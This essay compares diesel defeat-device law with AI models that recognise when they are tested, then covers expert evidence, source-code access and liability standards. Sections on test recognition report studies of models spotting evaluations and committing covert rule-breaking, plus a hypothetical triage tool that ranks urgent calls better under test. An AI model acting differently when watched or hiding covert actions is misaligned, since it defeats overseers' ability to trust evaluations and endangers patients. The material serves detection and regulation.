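A test result is good evidence only if the system works the same way during the test as in use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected the official test and ran the pollution controls at their best. Outside the test, it switched to a mode that let out far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's health. European courts have since had to decide what other software counts as cheating. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, and the diesel cases are the closest precedent.

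### What is a defeat device?

A 2007 EU regulation bans "defeat devices". It defines one as any element of design that senses temperature, speed or "any other parameter" in order to change how the emission controls work, and that makes them less effective in conditions that may "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". The ban has narrow exceptions, mainly for protecting the engine and keeping the car safe to drive.

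The definition does not mention the official test, and the "purpose" it describes is changing how the controls work, not fooling anyone. Read broadly, it makes software that turns the controls down in cold weather a defeat device, whatever the engineers intended. A narrower reading relies on the word "defeat" to limit the ban to software designed to cheat the test.

The Court of Justice first interpreted the definition of a defeat device in December 2020, in case C-693/18. The software in that case detected the official test and increased exhaust gas recirculation, which reduces NOx by sending some exhaust back into the engine to lower the combustion temperature. The Court held that the software was a defeat device even if the emission controls occasionally worked as well on the road as in the test. It also held that preventing ordinary wear and clogging did not justify the device.

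In *GSMB Invest* (C-128/20, 2022), the software allowed full recirculation only between 15°C and 33°C, and reduced it at high altitude. The official test took place at 20°C to 30°C, so the software did not need to recognize the test. The Court still found a defeat device, because Europeans often drive in weather colder than 15°C. In 2023 the Court added that buyers of such cars must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer.

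### The Pan-NOx judgment

In England, about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars sued the manufacturers. The High Court tried the main legal questions using 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The owners alleged that the manufacturers had used roughly 40 devices. They claimed that only about seven recognised the test, and that the others made the emissions controls work better in test conditions than elsewhere without recognising it.

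Lady Justice Cockerill (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others*, thought both sides' positions were extreme. The owners wanted the controls to work almost the same way from −15°C to 40°C. Under their argument, a setting that briefly reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10°C would be unlawful unless an exception applied. Some manufacturers came close to claiming that they could do anything as long as the car passed the test.

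On 10 July 2026 she adopted the narrow reading. On that reading, a defeat device must sense the test, or conditions at its boundary, and "objectively" operate with the purpose of making the controls work better during the test than outside it. She was influenced by how uncertain the alternatives were. The parties had spent a week of the trial, with four expert witnesses, on what counts as normal driving. In case a higher court disagreed with her, she put the limits of normal driving at 3°C to 30°C and an altitude of about 600 metres. She gave no weight to a 2017 internal study in which Mercedes had settled on −14°C to 36°C, because it covered markets worldwide and was not about this regulation.

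Only two devices met Cockerill's definition. In a later *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* ruling, Mr Justice Constable (2026) summarises how they worked. The Mercedes device kept the engine coolant cooler under test conditions, and a timer switched the device off slightly after the test would have ended. Mercedes' expert had no credible explanation for this. The Peugeot-Citroën device split the fuel injection in two when seven conditions coincided, as they did in the motorway part of the test. Cockerill accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot. But it ran for only one second in a road test and was most useful in the official test, so she found it unlawful. "Purpose" in her definition therefore depends heavily on what a device does, and an innocent main reason is not a complete defence.

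Every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan failed. On the broader reading, four of the eight devices alleged against Renault and four of the eight alleged against Nissan would have been unlawful. By the owners' count, 12 of the 20 sample cars would have contained at least one unlawful device.

Renault had proposed a third approach, under which the court would decide whether the emission controls worked less well overall, taking all pollutants into account. The owners' barrister objected that this was "non-justiciable" because it involved so many factors that anyone could reach a reasonable but subjective answer. The judge agreed. An AI standard that only prohibited a system from being "less safe overall" outside tests would be open to the same objection.

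### Proving what one setting did

The owners argued that less recirculation always means more NOx. If so, an expert could prove a breach by reading the software, without testing a car. Cockerill called this approach "desktop analysis" and held that it would rarely be enough. The rule holds only when nothing else changes, which is seldom the case in an engine. Under heavy load, for example, a smaller share of recirculated gas can reduce NOx just as much. The owners had dropped two allegations when tests contradicted the theory.

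But the test data were also hard to interpret. The cars were old, and engineers had to restore earlier versions of their software. Even in a laboratory, results for the same car could vary by 10% in either direction, so two tests could differ by up to 20% for no meaningful reason. The experts also disagreed about what to compare:

- They could switch a setting off and repeat the official test. This is well controlled, but it reveals nothing about a setting that operates only in colder weather than the test allows.
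- They could measure emissions on the road and compare them with the official limit, multiplied by an allowance for harsher conditions. Regulators use this to decide which cars to investigate, but it does not identify the setting responsible.
- They could compare short slices of different drives. It is hard to find two slices that match, and a measurement error matters more in a slice than in a whole test.

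No method was entirely satisfactory, and the judge could only name the "least worst options". The owners had the burden of proof, so the uncertainty counted against them.

### Criticism and appeals

The owners' solicitors, Leigh Day (2026), object that Britain now permits devices that would probably be illegal in the EU. The judge could depart from *GSMB Invest* because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* explains that she thought *GSMB Invest* rested on flawed legal reasoning and a factual error by the court that referred the case. The 2020 ruling still binds English courts on the points it decided, but it concerned software that did detect the test.

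On 8 October 2026 Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). A trial on compensation had been due to start on 26 October. The owners wanted to postpone it until after any appeal, but Constable kept the trial for the claims against Mercedes, which wanted its case resolved. Mercedes argued that the buyers had suffered no loss (Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*). The original timetable allowed up to eight weeks for the trial, so a decision may not come before 2027.

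In a dispute under the AI Act, the Court of Justice's approach matters more than the High Court's. The Act does not define a defeat device, and its requirement that high-risk systems perform "consistently" contains no reference to intent.

### How often do AI models recognise a test?

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The study shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or that they then behave differently.

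Developers have checked whether models write, unprompted, that they may be in a test. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (2025) found that the model did this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated safety audit. The model could have recognised tests more often than this, since a model may recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic therefore also suppressed internal signals associated with being tested, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often.

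In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, and the rate of these actions across 26 kinds of test fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested. When the researchers changed how often it did so, they found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

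By 2026 the problem was limiting what outside testers could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw no flagrant misbehaviour in early trials, but that the model often mentioned being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and an expert witness might have to tell a judge the same.

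These rates may not hold for newer models. A difference in behaviour can also work against the developer. A model that treats a dangerous request as an exercise may be more likely to help, and the test would then make it look less safe than it is.

### A cheat that nobody wrote

Carmakers' engineers chose the seven conditions and set the timer, but an AI system may behave differently under test without its developer having designed it to. Models learn from text that includes published tests and articles about testing, and many test scenarios look artificial. Training may also reward good behaviour mostly in exercises that resemble tests. A developer that releases whichever version scores best could unknowingly favour one that recognises tests.

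Suppose the emergency call tool contains a language model, and the supplier's test transcripts all carry a reference number in a format that real calls never have. The hospital's expert runs 2,000 old urgent calls through the tool twice, with and without that number, changing nothing else. The tool ranks 20 calls too low with the number and 80 without it. Ten calls are wrong both times, so 10 are wrong only with the number and 70 only without it. If the number made no difference, the 80 calls whose results changed should split about evenly, and the chance of 70 or more being wrong only without the number would be less than one in a billion.

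This is much better evidence than the diesel experts had, because a saved model does not age and an expert can change one detail at a time. The experiment also lets the expert distinguish test recognition from ordinary weaknesses. If the expert had compared clear test calls with real calls on bad lines, the gap might have shown only that the tool was not robust to poor sound.

A rule based on purpose might still not cover the tool. The hospital could argue that the tool "objectively" works better in tests, and that the Peugeot-Citroën device was unlawful despite its innocent main purpose. The supplier would answer that the judge inferred the device's purpose from engineers' choices, and that no one chose the tool's behaviour. The press summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) supports the supplier, since it says there must be "an intention" to make the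 controls work differently. The supplier's position would be weaker if it knew about the gap before the sale and kept quiet. The hospital could also try to show that the model itself aimed to mislead its testers, but that would be much harder to prove.

Under a rule based on effect, the hospital needs to show only that the tool does worse in normal use. The two rules can disagree in either direction, as the diesel findings show:

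| | Rule based on purpose | Rule based on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes coolant device | Unlawful | Not proved, because the evidence did not establish that it made the emission controls less effective |
| Renault setting that cut recirculation at high torque | Lawful | Unlawful |
| AI tool deliberately trained to spot tests, with no measurable gap | Breach | No breach |
| AI tool that learned to spot tests by accident, with error rates of 1% in tests and 4% in use | Probably no breach | Breach, if the gap is larger than the rule allows |

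A rule based on effect rather than intent suits AI better, because the patient faces the same danger whether or not anyone intended the system to behave differently when tested. But it should not be the only rule. If a supplier deliberately builds in test detection, all its test results are suspect, and a customer should not have to measure the damage before seeking a remedy.

### What a drafter could write

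A standard could combine the two rules in a clause like this:

*The supplier shall not design or train the system to detect tests in order to perform better in them. Whether or not anyone intended it, the share of urgent calls ranked too low shall not be more than 0.5 percentage points higher in normal use than in the tests reported to the customer.*

The drafter would also have to define normal use, or the parties might need their own week of expert evidence about it. For the triage tool, the definition could list the languages, call lengths and line quality that the hospital expects. The margin of 0.5 points is a choice, but some number is necessary because hardly any AI system will have exactly the same error rate in two sets of calls. Cockerill found that the diesel regulation set no minimum size for a reduction, so even a tiny one could count if the owners proved it.

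The clause should also specify how many calls to compare and who has to prove what. The hospital could have to prove that there is a gap, and the supplier that an exception applies. One sensible exception is a declared test mode that stops the tool from sending real ambulances. The supplier should have to keep the exact model and any test transcripts in which its output mentions being tested, and disclose them in a dispute.

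Even a careful comparison can fail if the model also recognises the expert's "normal" calls as a test. The hospital can check for this by comparing the expert's results with its records of real calls. If the tool ranks 4% of urgent calls too low in the expert's replay and 9% in live use, either it recognised the replay or the live calls were harder. To find out which, the expert could rerun those live calls with their original formatting and see whether the errors disappear.

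## How do judges choose between technical experts who disagree?

The hospital and the supplier would each hire an expert to run tests like these, and the two experts may reach opposite conclusions. The judge seldom has the training to repeat their work. In the United States, where a jury may decide the case, the judge first decides which experts the jury should hear. English judges usually decide civil cases alone, and they do more to make the experts narrow their disagreement before trial.

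### The American filter

Many American courts once followed *Frye v United States* (1923), and some states still do. Under *Frye*, the judge decides whether specialists in the field generally accept the expert's method. In *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1993), the US Supreme Court required federal judges to decide whether the method is valid and whether it fits the facts of the case. No single factor is decisive, but judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether there are standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it.

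*Kumho Tire v Carmichael* (1999) held that judges must also check the reliability of testimony from engineers and other experts who rely on experience. A tyre had burst and a passenger had died. The plaintiffs' expert inspected the tyre by sight and touch, found too few signs of misuse by his own criteria, and concluded that a defect was to blame. The Supreme Court accepted that an expert can learn a lot by inspecting a tyre, but it upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude his testimony because nothing showed that he could use those criteria to reliably tell a defect from misuse in this tyre.

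Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated expressly that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explains that many courts had been treating the requirements as points for the jury to weigh, when the judge should have decided them first.

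Suppose the hospital sued in a US federal court and its expert reran 1,000 calls with bad lines. He used an AI model to decide which rankings were wrong, and it flagged 40, a failure rate of 4%. The supplier's lawyers would ask how often the model makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 3% of correct rankings, a tool that failed on 10 calls would appear to fail on about 40, because the model would add about 30 false errors (3% of 990). The expert could fix this by having doctors check the flagged calls and a sample of the others. If he had never measured the model's error rate, the judge could reasonably exclude the 4% figure.

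An accurate method may still not fit the case. The expert might have tested a later version of the tool, or measured how well it resists deliberate attacks when the dispute is about how it performs over phone lines. General acceptance is harder to show, since many methods of evaluating AI are only months old. A court applying *Daubert* can still admit a new method if the expert has tested it and knows its error rate, but a court applying *Frye* could exclude it as too new to be generally accepted.

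Some of the best AI testers work largely from experience. A tester who says she has attacked fifty models and this one was unusually weak would face the same problem as the tyre expert. Under the committee's notes on Rule 702, such a witness must explain how her experience leads to her conclusion. She would do better to list the attacks she tried and how often each one worked on comparable systems.

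A judge's decision to exclude an expert can settle a case before any jury hears it. If the judge excludes the hospital's only expert, the hospital will usually lose for lack of evidence, whereas the supplier can sometimes win without an expert because it doesn't have the burden of proof. But the judge is not supposed to exclude an expert just because the other side's is more convincing. If both experts used reliable methods, the jury decides which one to believe, normally without giving reasons.

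### Experts who answer to the court

In English civil cases, a party needs the judge's permission to rely on an expert, and the judge should allow only the expert evidence that the case reasonably requires. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the client paying them. The judge can order the experts to meet and write a joint statement that lists what they agree on, what they dispute and why. At trial, the judge may question them together, a practice that began in Australia and is called "hot-tubbing".

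The two testers reached opposite verdicts on the triage tool from the same 1,000 calls. A joint statement would have shown that they disagreed only about which errors matter, which is a question for the judge. Hot-tubbing, in which experts give evidence together, can show this in a few minutes because the experts answer each other directly instead of answering a barrister.

The method depends on the experts' willingness to concede points. In the Post Office trial, the experts eventually agreed that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs, but those in the Irish pyrite case agreed on nothing important. The parties still choose and pay their own experts, and a confident speaker may do better in a joint session than a careful one.

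An English judge has to give reasons for preferring one expert over another. Judges often look for things they can check without technical training, such as whether an expert addressed unfavourable evidence, changed their mind when the facts changed, or relied on assumptions that other witnesses disproved. These are reasonable signs of care, but a careful expert can still be wrong.

### Two reviews of a breath tester

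American courts have had to resolve more detailed disputes about software. In New Jersey, 20 people accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from breath. The state's Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the evidence and report back. The manufacturer, Draeger, refused to disclose the source code (the instructions its programmers had written). King heard four months of testimony without the code and found the machine generally reliable.

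Draeger then joined the case. In its order in *State v. Chun* (2007), the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the case back so that the defendants could have the code analysed at their own expense. The court wanted one independent software company to do the review, but the two sides could not agree on one, and King felt ill-equipped to choose. The court let each side appoint its own reviewer. The reviewers reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony.

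The final ruling, *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 2008), describes a real error in the code. The machine takes two readings of each breath, one with infrared light and one with a fuel cell. If the results of two breaths are too far apart, it requires a third, which makes six readings. The programmer had left room for only four in one part of the calculation, so the machine could leave out the second fuel-cell reading. To use invented numbers, if that reading was the lowest valid one at 0.079% and the next lowest was 0.081%, the machine would report 0.081%, which is over the legal limit of 0.08%. Draeger's own expert found the error. The printouts showed all six readings correctly, so the court ordered the state to recalculate every test with three breaths.

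Both reviews also missed that the software sometimes adjusted the fuel-cell reading upwards to compensate for ageing. Draeger's programmer revealed this near the end of his testimony. The court accepted the adjustment, partly because the machine had correctly measured solutions with a known alcohol content. This is black-box testing, which compares a system's outputs with known answers without examining how it works inside.

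The defendants' expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors and criticised the code for following no recognised design standard. The judges regarded most of these criticisms as stylistic or theoretical, because nobody had shown that the alleged flaws led to wrong results. They declined to impose a coding standard, but they required the machine to print its software version on every report and the state to give detailed notice of future changes.

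The 2008 ruling covered machines calibrated under a set protocol, according to New Jersey Courts' summary of *State v Cassidy* (2018). In *Cassidy*, the Supreme Court found that results were unreliable if the police had calibrated the machine without a thermometer traceable to national measurement standards. That finding cast doubt on more than 20,000 tests. No code review could have found the calibration problem. Similarly, an expert who examines only the triage model may miss a mistake in how the hospital set it up.

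### Access to DNA software

In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Some of the DNA on them was too scarce or too mixed for traditional analysis, so the prosecution used the program TrueAllele. It compares how well the DNA data fit two theories, that Pickett contributed to the sample and that an unrelated person did.

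In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the prosecution's expert had co-founded the company that makes the TrueAllele software and had been involved in the studies supporting it. No independent study had checked whether the software correctly carried out its own statistical method. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, but the trial judge refused. Three judges of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reversed that decision, writing that without access Pickett would be "blindly accepting the company's assertions" about reliability.

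The judges in Pickett's case required a defendant to show a particular need before getting access to a program's code. In deciding, a judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's secrets, and anything else relevant to the case. Pickett met this test, so his expert could see the code under a protective order, which limits who may see secret material and what they may do with it. He was also entitled to records of the program's requirements, design, tests, bugs and changes.

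The appeal judges cited earlier reviews as evidence that access matters. One review, from 2017, found that New York City's DNA software was unreliable and did not work as intended. The judges also mentioned coding errors in STRmix, a competitor of TrueAllele. Within two weeks, STRmix's maker replied that some briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its product (STRmix, 2021).

Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reported that the state asked for the matter to be reconsidered. The appeal ruling decided only that the defence could examine the program, not whether TrueAllele was reliable. The argument continued in *State v Caneiro*, a later New Jersey case about STRmix, where the defence argued that testing the program on samples with known contributors could not replace formal checks of the software. The prosecution answered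 that the large number of such tests was convincing. The judge denied the defence's motion in an order of about 200 pages, which New Jersey Courts have published.

Both sides were partly right. Tests on known samples can show whether the program usually identifies the right people. They are less helpful for checking whether a match is a million times more likely than a coincidence, since nobody knows the true figure for a complex mixture. This is less of a problem for the triage tool because an expert can compare its rankings with hospital records.

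### Toyota's code before a jury

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when her 2005 Toyota Camry sped up. It left long skid marks and hit an embankment. She was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota blamed Bookout, while she and Schwarz's family blamed the software that controlled the throttle. *Bookout v Toyota* went to trial in 2013.

The plaintiffs' main software expert, Michael Barr, had examined Toyota's source code in a guarded room with no internet connection. He testified that a small corruption of the computer's memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, leaving the throttle open, and that the car's safety mechanisms would not always catch this. He also told the jury that the code broke the rules of MISRA C, a set of car industry coding guidelines, more than 80,000 times.

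Toyota could point to a 2011 study by NASA for the US road safety regulator, which had found no electronic fault that could cause such acceleration. Barr replied that NASA had wrongly believed the memory was protected against corruption. His argument was weakest on causation, because the software kept no record of the fault he described and he could not show directly that it had happened in Bookout's car.

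On 24 October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, which could have led to punitive damages, but the parties settled before the jury decided on them. No appeal court reviewed the verdict, so it is not a precedent. Nobody knows whether the jury relied on the memory fault, the broken coding rules or the skid marks. Within months, Toyota began talks to settle hundreds of similar claims.

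The New Jersey judges had dismissed very similar criticisms of the Alcotest's code. One good reason for the difference is the type of failure. Anyone can check a breath tester with a solution of known alcohol content, and if it measures thousands of samples correctly, untidy code matters less. A memory fault that occurs once in millions of hours of driving will rarely appear in a test, so how engineers wrote the code may be the best available evidence. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) finds more generally that American courts treat technical standards first as a problem of evidence, and that the outcome depends partly on whether an expert with a reliable method presents them.

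### When there is no code to read

The triage tool contains ordinary code, for example to display the ranking. But the ranking itself comes from a neural network, which an expert cannot read like code. The records that Pickett's lawyers obtained do have rough equivalents:

| Record in *Pickett* | Equivalent for the triage tool | What an expert can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The exact saved model with its settings and instructions, and the software around it | How the tool ranks any given call |
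| Program requirements | Intended callers and written limits on failure rates | What the supplier was trying to achieve |
| Test records | Every test call, the correct ranking and the tool's ranking, including in tests the supplier did not publish | Whether the published failure rate is typical |
| Bug reports | Complaints from hospitals, and logs of rankings that nurses changed | What the supplier knew, and when |
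| Change logs | Dates and contents of all updates | Which version ranked the fatal call |

The ability to rerun the model matters most. Some AI systems include a random element, so the expert should run the fatal call through the model many times. Suppose that in 200 runs, the tool gives the call a rank of 4 in 30 and a more urgent rank in the other 170. The tool then makes this error about 15% of the time, which is too often to call the error that night a freak event. A supplier that had tested this call only once would have had about an 85% chance of missing the error.

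Rerunning is much less useful for rare failures. A tool that fails on one call in 100,000 has about a 97% chance of getting through 3,000 test calls without failing. Barr could look for rare faults in Toyota's code, but experts have no equally dependable way to find them in a neural network. They can search for calls that make the tool fail, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

The supplier will probably object that the model is a trade secret. That justifies controlling the expert's access but seldom refusing it. The expert usually needs to run the model but not to take a copy, so the supplier could install it on a sealed computer. The expert could bring the test calls without showing them to the supplier first. A protective order could also temporarily bar the expert from working for a competitor. To confirm that the installed model is the version from the night of the call,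 the expert can compare its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file, with one recorded earlier.

The hospital could not rely on *Pickett* alone, because that decision rested partly on the constitutional rights of a defendant who might go to prison. But American civil courts have their own broad powers to order disclosure. If the supplier still refuses, the judge may be able to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the supplier's case. King thought he could make that assumption when Draeger withheld its code, but he later found the machine reliable, so the hospital would be unwise to depend on the assumption alone.

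### The stalled US rule on AI evidence

Sometimes a party wants to use AI output as evidence without calling an expert. A hospital manager might testify that she gave a chatbot the transcript and that it ranked the call 1. Rule 702 would apply if an expert relied on the chatbot, but no American rule clearly covers a manager who only reports its answer. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor who considers this the main gap in rules that otherwise work well for AI.

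Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. During the public comment period, from August 2025 to February 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. Most commenters thought the phrase "machine-generated" covered too much. Some saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already occurring in criminal cases.

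On 7 May 2026 the committee postponed its decision on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 until it had consulted technologists in the autumn. It also redrafted the rule to cover only "artificial intelligence" and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

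The notes to the redraft are still a good guide for a judge. They recommend asking whether someone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have had access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually treat the result as unreliable. But the side relying on it can overcome this by having an expert explain the training and by showing that the error rate is low, for example through validation studies. The judges took a similar approach to the Alcotest, whose accuracy on known solutions reassured them about code that the experts had not fully understood.

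### Who is qualified, and who is independent?

The parties may struggle to find experts at all. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary on American law, warns that judges may lack deep technical knowledge and that there are too few qualified independent auditors. Parties looking for expert witnesses would have to draw on the same small group.

Many AI safety experts have ties to the developers. A study that broke 12 published defences against attacks on AI models had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Apollo Research worked with OpenAI on a study of covert actions by AI models. Such work is valuable partly because the researchers had access that outsiders lack. But if a hospital sues a supplier whose tool runs on one of these developers' models, it may find that the best-qualified experts have worked for that developer, own its shares or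 hope for another contract with it. Some may also have signed confidentiality agreements that limit what they can say.

Excluding everyone with such ties would remove much of the available knowledge. In the Alcotest case, Draeger's own expert found the most serious error, and the company's programmer disclosed the adjustment that both reviews had missed. A better rule would require experts to disclose their employment, payments, shares and confidentiality agreements from, say, the past five years. The judge could then give more weight to results that the other side's expert has reproduced.

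The court can also appoint its own expert. German and French courts normally do this in technical cases, so the invented hospital, which is in the EU, might well face a single court expert. US federal judges can do this too but seldom do. A neutral expert has no client to please, costs less than two experts, and would help a family that could not afford its own. A neutral expert can also tell the judge if one side's expert holds a fringe view.

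The main danger is that the appointed expert effectively decides the case. When Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed American federal judges for the Federal Judicial Center in 1993, they found that cases nearly always came out the way the appointed expert advised. The advice may simply have been good. But AI testers disagree about basic questions, such as which errors to count, and a single expert can settle these without the judge noticing that there was a choice. It is also hard to find an expert both sides trust, as the New Jersey court discovered.

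A judge could reduce this danger by limiting the neutral expert to running tests that both sides had agreed on and reporting the results. The parties' own experts would argue about what the results mean, and the judge would still decide how many errors are too many. This would also avoid the cost of a second set of tests.

### Would a specialist court do better?

England's Technology and Construction Court, part of the High Court, hears disputes about buildings, engineering and computer systems. Its judges are lawyers, not engineers, but they have long experience of technical evidence. The offshore wind dispute between E.ON and MT Højgaard began there, and the Supreme Court ultimately agreed with the specialist judge. The hospital's contract claim would suit this court well if English law applied.

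At the Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and serves 18 EU countries, some judges are scientists or engineers who sit and vote alongside legally trained judges. They can recognise a bad technical argument without waiting for the other side to expose it. However, the parties cannot cross-examine a judge, so a technical judge's mistaken assumption may go unchallenged unless the court raises it during the hearing. Many of the technical judges also work part-time as patent attorneys, which creates conflicts of interest much like those among AI experts. The court handles only patents, so using this approach for AI safety disputes would require a new court.

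In arbitration, the hospital and the supplier could choose an arbitrator who has evaluated AI systems professionally. That person could follow the experts' evidence more easily, and the supplier would worry less about its trade secrets. But arbitrators cannot bind the dead man's family or a regulator, who never agreed to arbitration. The parties usually have little chance to appeal if the arbitrator gets the facts wrong, and the arbitrator would come from the same small pool as the expert witnesses.

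Evidence that specialised judges reach better decisions is limited. In *Courting Specialization* (2009), David Schwartz compared how ordinary American federal judges and the much more specialised judges of the US International Trade Commission interpreted patents. He found no evidence that the specialists' interpretations held up better on appeal. Appeal results are an imperfect measure, because the appeal court may itself be wrong. Interpreting a patent is also different from judging whether 300 test calls were enough.

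Experience might help more before the trial than during it. A judge who has handled a similar case will know to order the supplier immediately to preserve the exact version of the model. The judge will also know to settle the terms of access before the experts write their reports. King had heard four months of testimony before the defendants' reviewers saw any of the Alcotest's code.

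## Does meeting a standard protect a developer from liability?

Even if the experts agree that the triage tool met every applicable technical standard, the supplier could still lose. Most American courts treat compliance as evidence of care or safety and decide for themselves whether it was enough. The EU's new product liability law treats compliance similarly, but makes it easier for an injured person to rely on a breach of mandatory safety rules. Developers usually get firmer protection only if a legislature has expressly granted it.

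### Careless conduct and defective products

Courts judge the supplier's conduct in a negligence claim and the tool itself in a product liability claim. A supplier can take care and still sell a defective tool, or be careless and sell a safe one by luck, so an injured person's lawyers often make both claims.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under this formula, a person should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is best understood as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

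Suppose the triage supplier could test its tool on bad phone lines and fix what it finds for €60,000. This would lower the chance of a death over the tool's life by 5 percentage points, and a court would value the loss at €3 million. P × L is then €150,000, more than the cost, so the supplier should do the work. If the work lowered the chance by only 1 point, P × L would be €30,000, and the supplier would not have to do it under the formula. It might still have to under the British "gross disproportion" test, because the cost is only twice the benefit.

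Courts rarely have these numbers, and a supplier that never tested on bad lines does not know P. Judges and juries mostly use the formula to organise their reasoning rather than to calculate a result.

The formula does not include what other companies do. Hand had already dealt with industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers and missed the weather warnings. Their owners pointed out that tug companies did not generally supply radios. But a radio cost little compared with the cargo, and Hand held the owners liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

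*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this case that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States. A court can ask why a developer ignored the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, even if no law required the developer to follow it. But the case also limits the protection a standard gives. If the triage supplier's competitors all skip tests on bad lines, and the standard permits this, a court can find the whole industry careless.

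American courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective, and some states use both. Under the consumer-expectations test, courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh the design's dangers against its benefits, often by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm.

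Most callers don't know how a triage tool handles missing words, so a jury has little basis for applying the consumer-expectations test. The family's lawyer could still argue that nobody expects a tool that missed half of a call to rank it. The risk-utility test gives the experts more to measure. The family could propose a design that sends such calls to a nurse unranked, and the supplier could reply that this would overload the nurses on a busy night.

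### What 107 American cases show

Hurwitz and Lu studied how American courts use technical standards in injury and product cases. They searched a legal database for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability" and selected 107 cases in which a standard mattered. They gave their summaries and an outline to an AI model, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the analysis, which Hurwitz revised.

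The researchers checked for invented material partly by asking the model whether it was making anything up. That is a weak check, and one footnote in the published article still merges two unrelated cases, *Estate of Hicks v Dana* and *Church Insurance v Trippe*, into one citation. The sample also omits unreported decisions and cases that settled early, so it can't show how often compliance helps a company. It is more useful as a collection of arguments judges have accepted and rejected.

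In these cases, compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, and a breach was rarely enough by itself to prove carelessness. In *Bhoodai v Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia let jurors consider ISO standards as one factor, but would not tell them that a violation automatically proved carelessness. Even breaking a law may not prove it. In *Brown v Shyne* (1926), a man who practised medicine without a licence had injured a patient, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not itself show that he had treated her carelessly.

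Hurwitz and Lu suggest seven questions for predicting what a court will do with a standard:

- Is the claim about negligence or about a defective product, and what kind of defect?
- What is the standard supposed to prove?
- Who wrote it, and how?
- Does it apply to this defendant and this danger?
- Did it exist at the relevant time?
- Is the real dispute about an expert's method?
- Does a law give compliance a special effect?

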